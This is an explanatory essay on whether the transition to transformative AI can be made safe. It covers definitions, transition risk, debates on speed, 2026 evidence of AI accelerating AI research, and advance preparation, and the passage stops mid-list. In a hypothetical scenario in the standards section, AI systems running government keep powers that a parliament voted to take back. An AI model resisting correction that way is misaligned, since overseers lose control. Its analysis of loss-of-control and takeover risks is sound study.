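# Can the transition to transformative AI be made safely, and what would that require?

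## What is the AI transition, and what would count as coming through it safely?

The AI transition is the period between a world in which artificial intelligence (AI) mostly assists people and a settled one in which it can do most work better than they can. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls it a technological adolescence. Many people expect the transition to change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They disagree about how long it will last, what could go wrong and who, if anyone, should guide it.

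In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, then at Oxford, sketch how the transition might end. Cheap machines with general intelligence could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and economic growth would speed up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. (Two orders of magnitude would turn annual growth of 3 per cent into 300 per cent.) They assume this scenario rather than forecast it, and examine what good policy would look like if it came true.

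### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The phrase comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 was running the American funder Open Philanthropy (it has since changed its name). In Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he defined it as AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He could see that this left a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of these ways:

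- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half its wages, unaided and for roughly what it would cost to hire people.
- It could take the form of surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI-based technology that is itself the main driver of the change.

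Even so, the idea is loosely defined. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares earlier definitions, objects that nobody has spelled out what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. Luke Muehlhauser conceded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford, also requires the change to happen over a much shorter period than the earlier revolutions took. This is a substantial addition, because a society that has a decade to adjust is in a different position from one that has generations.

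Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. The word describes what a system can do, while "transformative" describes its effect on the world, so an AI can be one without being the other. Karnofsky gives the example of an AI that reads the scientific literature, comes up with hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. It might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did while being very bad at many other things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) falls between transformative AI and superintelligence, and usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can.

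An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI doing the work of improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in a 1959 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He said that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. His better-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could presumably design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded, in a passage that Scientific American's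 *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints, that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

That proviso is easy to read past. Good was relying on the machine itself to supply the method of controlling it.

The singularity is the supposed point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast and deep to predict in advance. John von Neumann used the word in conversation in the 1950s, about accelerating technology in general. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied it to minds greater than human ones. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought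 such minds could come from AI, but also from large computer networks that "wake up", from people merging closely enough with computers to count as superhuman, or from using biology to improve the brain directly.

Other writers use "singularity" more loosely. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* lists several senses, from the disruption of a single industry, such as photography, to Ray Kurzweil's period of change so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life. People who say they do or don't believe in "the singularity" may therefore mean different things by it.

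Vinge's subtitle was *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, but he was not very optimistic. He thought that nobody could prevent the singularity, since any country or company that held back would only let a rival get there first, and that confining a superhuman machine was impractical. He thought people still had some freedom to set the initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where a small nudge matters but it may be unclear which nudge is the right one.

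### Transition risk and background risk

Good opened his 1965 paper by writing that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, whereas Vinge asked how people might survive having built one. The two are compatible if humanity faces danger both from building such a machine and from not building it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a distinction that makes these two dangers easier to think about.

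Transition risk is the one-off risk of disaster from passing through a change. Background risk accumulates for every year one stays in the present condition. Bostrom calls these step risk and state risk, respectively; *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that Toby Ord, another philosopher, prefers "transition risk" to "step risk". The standard example of background risk is an asteroid strike. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. A transition risk, by contrast, begins when the change begins, and postponing the change does not by itself make the risk larger or smaller.

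Surgery is an everyday example. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient has a weak artery with a 1 per cent chance of bursting fatally in any year, and that an operation would cure it but kills 5 per cent of the people who have it. If the operation never gets safer, waiting only adds risk. After ten years the background risk comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, and the operation still lies ahead. But if surgeons are improving, and in three years the operation will kill only 1 per cent, the patient who waits until then faces a background risk of about 3 per cent and a transition risk of 1 per cent. The total is just under 4 per cent, which is lower than the 5 per cent risk of operating today. Delay lowers the total risk when the operation gets safer faster than the disease does harm, but not when surgeons have stopped improving or the disease is worse than it looked.

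Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, which he considers a closer analogy than Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality, because the paper takes the standpoint of people now alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that if anyone builds AGI, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Jack Clark, *Import AI 445*, 2026).

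Yet in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the same philosopher judged the background risk of waiting to be low compared with the transition risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to the book. The two judgments are closer than they seem, because the size of the background risk depends heavily on whether one is counting the deaths of individuals or the end of humanity. If medicine does not improve, everyone now living will die within a century or so, but the species would very probably survive. An argument about how long to wait can therefore go wrong on this point even if its claims about AI are correct.

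The surgical picture leaves out the background risk after a transition, which could be higher than before, just as a successful operation can leave a patient with a new chronic illness. Ord thinks this has already happened once. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he said that the dangers people posed to themselves rose above the natural ones with the atomic bomb. He calls the condition worth reaching existential security, which *What is existential security?* describes as a state in which the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. Keeping the risk low enough over the long term is demanding, because even a steady risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over a thousand years.

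### Four standards of success

Writers on the subject often use the terms "safe" and "goes well" without defining them. These terms could refer to at least four different standards, and a transition can meet some while failing others.

The least demanding standard for a safe transition is that humanity survives. Extinction is comparatively easy to define, and nearly everyone agrees it would count as failure.

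A higher standard is that people keep control of their affairs. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct them. In 1951, Alan Turing said that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. Ord compares our position to that of chimpanzees, which are fairly clever but at the mercy of humans because humans are cleverer. He told Fitch that if AI outperforms people at almost every task, it is hard to see what would keep people in charge of their own future. Even if AI systems were perfectly obedient, a small group could use them to take control away from everyone else.

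In Vinge's best case, people who chose to remain ordinary humans would be alive and comfortable but might not be in control. The most he hoped for them was benign treatment, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

Another standard is that most people do not end up much worse off during the transition. Discussions of catastrophe tend to omit it, partly because Bostrom set up the field in 2002 by defining an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Endgame Philosophy* objects that this sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", since it puts mass suffering from which humanity eventually recovers into a lesser class. This is a good objection to anyone who treats the definition as a full list of what matters, but Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn do not do that in their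 later work. They want policy to reduce turbulence as well as avoid destruction, and they discuss who gets what under a separate heading.

Hardship during the transition can also make the other standards harder to meet. In Ord's example, AI leaves most workers unemployed and governments cannot work out how to support them. Desperate policies and new ideologies may follow, leaving society less able to handle any other danger.

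The most ambitious of the four standards is that good futures stay open. The threat to this is lock-in, where an arrangement of power or values becomes very hard to reverse. Ord describes two bad outcomes that don't involve extinction. One is a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and nobody can ever escape it. The other is a collapse so complete that the survivors remain foragers forever. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term "viatopia" for a state of society from which people could still reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be.

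In the following scenario, the transition meets the standard of survival and no other. Over fifteen years AI systems take over most office work and then, with better robots, most manual work. No engineered plague escapes and no great war breaks out. Wages fall below what a family needs, governments that relied on income tax cannot make up the difference, and most people become much poorer than their parents were. Meanwhile ministries hand budgets, policing and the courts to systems that do the job faster and with fewer mistakes, until no official can follow the reasoning behind the orders issued in their name. A parliament votes to take some of these powers back, but the systems have instructions to protect public order, class the vote as a threat to it, and keep the powers. By then nobody remembers how to run a country without them. A hundred years later the population is still eight billion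 and the same rules are in force.

That outcome is a success if only extinction counts as failure. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition it is an existential catastrophe, but only because it is permanent. If the parliament won after forty years, it would no longer be one, even though people would have lived in the same poverty for those forty years. So one writer's 5 per cent chance of disaster and another's 50 may be estimates of different events rather than a disagreement about AI.

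### The main positions

The proposals for getting through the transition fall roughly into five groups. Some of them can be combined.

- Change will be slow enough to manage as usual. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did.
- Competition will produce safety. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen would let companies of every size build as fast as they can, and would use AI itself as the main defence against its misuse.
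- Governments should build public capacity now and regulate later, which was Rishi Sunak's line as British prime minister in 2023, when he declined to rush into legislation and set up a state institute to test AI models.
- Developers should pace development together. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all then at OpenAI, floated a version of this in 2023: an agreed limit on how much the most capable AI could improve each year.
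- Governments should prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely, and strong public support for doing so, as the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, urged in a public statement in 2025.

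## How fast could the transition be, and why does speed matter?

All of these proposals need time, and their supporters disagree about how much there will be. The decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would leave room for trial and error, new laws and retraining. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI that can do research would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. Neither pair had much evidence from inside AI companies when they wrote. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released some, and it gives a little support to both views.

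### A century in a decade

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the world's human research effort (the number of researchers multiplied by how productive each one is) grows slowly, by about 4 per cent a year. They compare this with AI research effort, which they measure as the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to match the AI's contribution.

The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold each year, and running a model of a given ability gets about ten times more efficient. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. That is growth of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the growth rate of human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the true figure would be higher, because companies can use the same gains for smarter models instead of more copies.

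Even if AI's research effort grows 25-fold each year, it will add little at first if it starts from almost nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that AI contributes a thousandth as much research as people do. After one year it would contribute 2.5 per cent as much, after two years about 62 per cent, and after three years more than 15 times as much. The world's research would look ordinary for most of that period. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades and could do so within one.

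A century of progress in a decade would take much more than ten times the usual research effort, because people make the easy discoveries first and researchers working in parallel duplicate or obstruct one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard model of economic growth and find that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, which is close to doubling every year.

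They then ask whether AI could supply this without any help from AI improving itself. In their conservative scenario, developers have run out of electric power for larger training runs by the time AI matches human researchers. Over the following ten years, better algorithms still make AI 10,000 times more efficient, and companies still add 1,000 times as much computing power for running it. Multiplying these gives a ten-million-fold increase, which on their model would bring more than three hundred years of progress. (Their later summary of the conservative case says ten billion, which doesn't match their own table, but the smaller number is more than enough for the argument.)

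The trends behind these figures are uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, but in a footnote they give a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8 for 2022 to 2024. The argument has such a wide margin that errors of this size might not matter. A more serious problem is that research needs more than thinking. A drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, however clever its designers are.

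MacAskill and Moorhouse have two main replies. The first is that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so very fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress in medicine. The second is that with so much AI labour available, people could design far better experiments and learn more from each one. To allow for any remaining slowdown, they raise the required increase in research from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. That extra factor of ten is a guess, and if experiments set a hard limit in some field, more thinking won't remove it. Their first reply also means accepting that a hundred years of progress in mathematics alongside ten in medicine would look very different from the last century's progress. They judge a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not", which seems about as strong a claim as the argument can support.

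### Software, technology and industry

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three kinds of acceleration that could follow one another. In a software feedback loop, AI improves itself as Good imagined, but only by finding better algorithms to run on the same computers. This might not lead to an explosion, although Good was certain it would. One generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the next, which might then improve its successor by only 1.5 times, and so on until progress levelled off. Rapid progress lasts only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles performance, many times over. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of this is roughly even.

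In the technology explosion, the acceleration spreads to the rest of science and engineering, which could fit a century of progress into a decade. An industrial explosion would come later. Factories currently need people, so adding machines eventually stops raising output. If AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all human labour, robots could build more robots, along with the mines, power stations and chip factories to supply them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could then double every few years or even every few months. They expect a slow start, since people would have to build the first good robots and today's general-purpose robots are, in their view, very clumsy.

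Evidence that one stage of the transition will be fast is weak evidence that the next will be. Nearly everything AI companies have measured concerns software, where an agent can run an experiment in minutes and a computer can check the result. A company could speed up its own AI research enormously while hospitals, farms and building sites carried on as before.

### When technology speeds up and institutions do not

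Speed matters when technology accelerates while people and institutions keep their old pace. If everything went ten times faster, people included, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the mismatch asymmetric acceleration, and illustrate it by imagining that the technology of the past century arrived when it did, but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

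The history of nuclear weapons illustrates how this would affect decisions. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, and the United States bombed Hiroshima 32 months later. At ten times the speed, that interval would be a little over three months. The 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

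Many peacetime delays are hard to remove because they exist for good reasons. In late 2020 the American drug regulator, the FDA, held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this was partly because the FDA must give the public at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times faster, five months' worth of change at the old pace would happen in those 15 days. Diplomacy is slower. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. If it had taken as long to set up while technology was moving ten times faster, 120 years' worth of weapons development would have happened before it opened.

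AI advisers might help officials keep up, at least with some kinds of decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that fast progress would give people less time to notice and correct mistakes, and that human institutions learn mostly by making mistakes. They don't claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress overall.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the transition will be slower. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal technologies despite their importance, and expect it to reach society as those did, in stages that each take time. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it. People and firms gradually start using the products, and eventually organisations and laws change to suit the new tool. Most of the economic benefit comes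 in that last stage.

Electricity is their main example. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains took about 40 years, because owners had to rebuild their factories around the production line and change how people worked.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, an American health-records company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its alerts could come after treatment had begun. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of failure slows product development as well as adoption, because developers often discover a product's flaws only when it is used in the real world. Self-driving cars, for example, needed years on real roads.

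Experts also expect a long gap between AI gaining a capability and society using it. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this gap to the time it takes to deploy a technology after inventing it. They also warn that different wording can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, though that leaves most of the 69-year gap unexplained.

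Reports from firms fit this picture. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Taken alone, these answers are evidence against the view that AI is already transforming the economy. They are weaker evidence against the view of MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect little to happen until AI research effort rivals the human total. Executives might give the same answers a year before a sudden jump, which also makes MacAskill and Moorhouse's theory hard to test in advance.

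Slow adoption is less reassuring than it seems. For most people to benefit from AI, millions of organisations have to change, but some of the dangers require only one to do so. The atomic bomb changed every country's position when a single government had it. The contrast isn't absolute, because armies do test weapons before relying on them. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions take decades to adjust, a fast-moving group of developers would leave those institutions further behind. Slow adjustment makes the transition safer only if it also slows down the technology.

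### What AI does inside AI companies

AI companies adopt AI unusually quickly. By October 2026, OpenAI researchers were each running coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves) for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

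The models had also improved. In November 2026, the strongest publicly available models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that all three scored within four points of one another on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Companies also had stronger, unreleased models.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a follow-up that November, OpenAI estimated that between March and October the share of real research tasks its agents finished unaided rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent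 for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also varied widely by type of task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing software for the systems that run finished models.

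People still supplied most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who handle the first and largest stage of training, said people came up with every central idea behind September's GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still named only ideas that came from people, Infobae reports.

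This activity shows that OpenAI is using a great deal of AI, but not that its research is going faster. OpenAI itself warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures. One way to check is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI models. On OpenAI's internal version, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's own figure for the whole field since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two figures cover different periods and models, but taken at face value they imply progress about a sixth faster, while agent use rose elevenfold in five months.

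The evidence of a larger speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own capability index, the figure was 1.9 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

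This is probably the best single piece of evidence for a fast transition, but outsiders can't properly check it. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also acknowledges that the index could exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, so they do not seem to have been looking for this result. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's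 early-warning threshold for automated research.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is unconvinced that superintelligence is close. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he points out that the public acceleration at Anthropic was partly the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR saw data that they did not, but Anthropic has hidden much of it, so outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement.

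Naam's main evidence is the length of the tasks AI can finish, measured by how long they would take a person. On METR's tests, the longest tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time had reached about four hours by early 2026. From the companies' records of real research work, Naam calculates that the equivalent was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for badly specified tasks and broken tools. Forecasters who extrapolate from tests would have expected a figure 33 times higher at OpenAI. That gap is only about five doublings, so it might delay the predicted progress rather than rule it out. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because real-world performance at OpenAI improved much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

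OpenAI's 46 per cent and Naam's 16 minutes describe the same agents at different standards of reliability. Which standard matters depends on how easily someone can catch a mistake. A programmer can run four agents on a problem and throw away the three that fail, but a hospital can't take that approach to treating patients. AI may therefore speed up AI research well before it is dependable enough for most other work, which is roughly what the research figures and the executives' answers show.

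### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A company can use AI to speed up its research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues, economists at METR and several universities, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without adding people, chips or other outside inputs. They ask how much further improvement an initial improvement produces after one cycle, in which research improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research.

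Their rough estimate goes as follows. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling each year, so they assume that 1 per cent more research brings about 1 per cent better algorithms. An improvement of 1 per cent in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. The remaining link is how much one index point adds to research. Writing *e* for that gain, the loop sustains itself if

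1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1,

so *e* has to be greater than about 0.15. Each extra point of capability must make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual value, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the time of the earlier model had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey about a different recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is roughly 4. On these numbers, an initial 1 per cent gain in research leads to a further gain of a little under 0.6 per cent, then one of about a third of a per cent, and the gains eventually die away.

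However, the total is still more than 2 per cent. A loop too weak to sustain itself can greatly amplify progress while companies keep hiring people and buying chips, so this result is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. If companies stopped getting new chips, progress driven by such a loop would slow, while a self-sustaining loop would keep going.

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and it could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. However, it averages over a period when the gain per point was probably rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about algorithms. Their paper lists another estimate, covering every stage of training, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing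 only that number lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which 9 per cent would already exceed. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. "Not yet, but getting stronger" is a fair reading of their result, but the main point is that researchers have measured very little.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might stall. If AI greatly improves one part of training but not another, the neglected part eventually accounts for nearly all the cost, and further gains in the first barely reduce the total. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, software that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Experiments need computing power as well as ideas, and by one estimate 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. METR saw no evidence at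 Anthropic of a major obstacle in the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the obstacles several times during the assessment.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might improve quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but slowly at work that depends on judgment or on events in the physical world. Progress in the narrow fields could still speed up the others, for instance if AI discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. People outside the companies can also slow progress. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and a loop that still depends on new chips also depends on data centres to house them.

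## What has to be prepared in advance, and what can be left for later?

If AI is about to do a century's research in a decade, a lot of preparation may be wasted effort. A lawyer could spend next year drafting rules for a technology that arrives in 2035, but by then AI may be able to write better ones in an afternoon, with the actual technology to examine.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that alignment is the only problem worth working on now, but they state the case for it well. A superintelligence is aligned if it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend. The argument is that if developers build one that isn't aligned and it takes over, nobody will get to use the plans made for other problems, and if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve those problems.

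The poor record of early regulation strengthens the case for waiting. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, gives two American examples. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill covering only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but its threshold would have been out of date within months, because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill.

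### What cannot wait

The argument for waiting doesn't account for the order in which dangers and the AI that could address them may arrive. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI able to distort public debate may well come before AI able to police it. They also expect the danger of people using AI to seize power to come before the danger of AI seizing power by itself, since a would-be dictator already has money, followers or an official position. Aligned superintelligence would not help afterwards, because the people who had seized power would control it.

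Another difficulty is that "people can ask it to solve their other problems" may not be true of people in government. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best AI models on sale to the public. Politicians choose advisers partly for their loyalty, and might choose AI advisers the same way.

Some solutions also work only if people act early enough. Treaties take years to negotiate, and whoever runs a government or an AI company when superintelligence arrives will probably have been in the job for some time. Machine-learning researchers could collectively refuse to work for reckless companies, but this would give them little leverage once AI can do their jobs.

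The reply amounts to three questions, and a problem can wait if the answer to each is no. Will the problem arrive before the right people can use AI that can solve it? Will a good solution stop being available before then? Could work done now make the AI's help come sooner or be more useful? MacAskill and Moorhouse think nanotechnology can mostly wait, although they would still like a few people to become experts in it.

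### Three cases

**A power-sharing agreement.** The United States and China could promise that whichever gets superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. This holds if each extra per cent is worth less than the one before. Suppose that a share *s* of the total is worth √*s*. Then a guaranteed 20 per cent is worth about 0.45, and a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.2.

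On the same assumption, a country that gives itself a probability *p* of winning will accept any share above *p*². At even odds each side needs just over 25 per cent, which leaves about half the total to bargain over. Once one side has won, its *p* is 1 and it has no reason to accept less than everything. So the two sides have to agree early, while neither knows who will lead. Even then, they could fail to agree if both are overconfident. Two governments that each put their chances at 80 per cent would each demand more than 64 per cent, which adds up to more than the total.

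Enforcement is a bigger problem, because a winner with overwhelming power could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments are very hard to make here, and suggest that AI might help, for example through automated armies that provably cannot violate a treaty. But those tools may not exist by the time the deal has to be made. Their proposal to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across several democratic countries is more practical for now. It would not protect China, but it would give the leader's allies some leverage that doesn't depend on the leader keeping its promise.

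The Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a country or company that built the first large industry in space could come to dominate all others without fighting anyone. This problem would arise late, when superintelligence might have excellent ideas about it, but the opportunity to set precedents comes early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant treaty has lasted nearly sixty years with hardly a change.

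That durability is also a reason for caution, since a detailed property code written before anyone has mined an asteroid could last just as long. The test therefore favours an interim rule. Governments could agree now that nobody may send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval, and that seizing resources within it for exclusive use is illegal. They could decide who gets what once they have better advice. If such a seizure were clearly illegal, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

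**A cure for a disease.** Waiting looks much better in this case. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, a chemist searching for candidates by hand makes a difference only in the years before then, but those years still count. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disease kills 500,000 people a year and a research programme has a one-in-ten chance of finding a cure two years before AI would. The programme would save 100,000 lives in expectation. The test does support changing the mix of work, however. Gathering good medical data now could help AI find a cure sooner. Setting up clinical trials in advance could also speed things up, since testing what AI finds will still take time.

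### Public understanding

Ordinary citizens, like the country that might lose the race, have bargaining power now and may not have it later. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), a post on his blog dw2, the futurist David Wood argues that "leverage is gone" once AI can do almost every job better than people, and that most people will then have no economic value and be at the mercy of the few who own the systems. He thinks this could happen even if the owners aren't wicked, because each would fear attack by the others and put their own security ahead of sharing.

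Wood therefore thinks a good outcome depends on what the public understands and does beforehand. The preparation has to be collective, because one reckless group can undo the work of a careful one. In an earlier post he listed five things people need to understand: the catastrophic risks, the bottlenecks where governments could apply controls (such as the supply of advanced chips), how compliance can be checked, the benefits that would still be available under such controls, and why it is useful to start with small agreements. He claims that any organisation can be governed if there is enough public or political will. As a precedent, he cites nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet. He thinks the theory helped to change the attitudes of American and Soviet leaders in the 1980s.

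Wood now prioritises a pause in development over governing AGI as it arrives, and thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the world will agree to a pause. One of his readers put the chance at 1 per cent. Wood calls his own estimate a guess, and the reader's is also a guess.

The weak point is that people who understand the danger may not act on it in the way Wood wants. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, takes superintelligence as seriously as Wood does, and concluded that the American government should and would spend trillions on building it first. A public that learned only the first item on Wood's list might well agree with Aschenbrenner. Wood needs people to believe both that the danger is real and that controls can work, and the first belief is probably easier to spread.

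### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock propose preparations that don't require agreement about how dangerous AI is. Governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, while building up the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. The published essay rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to handle them.
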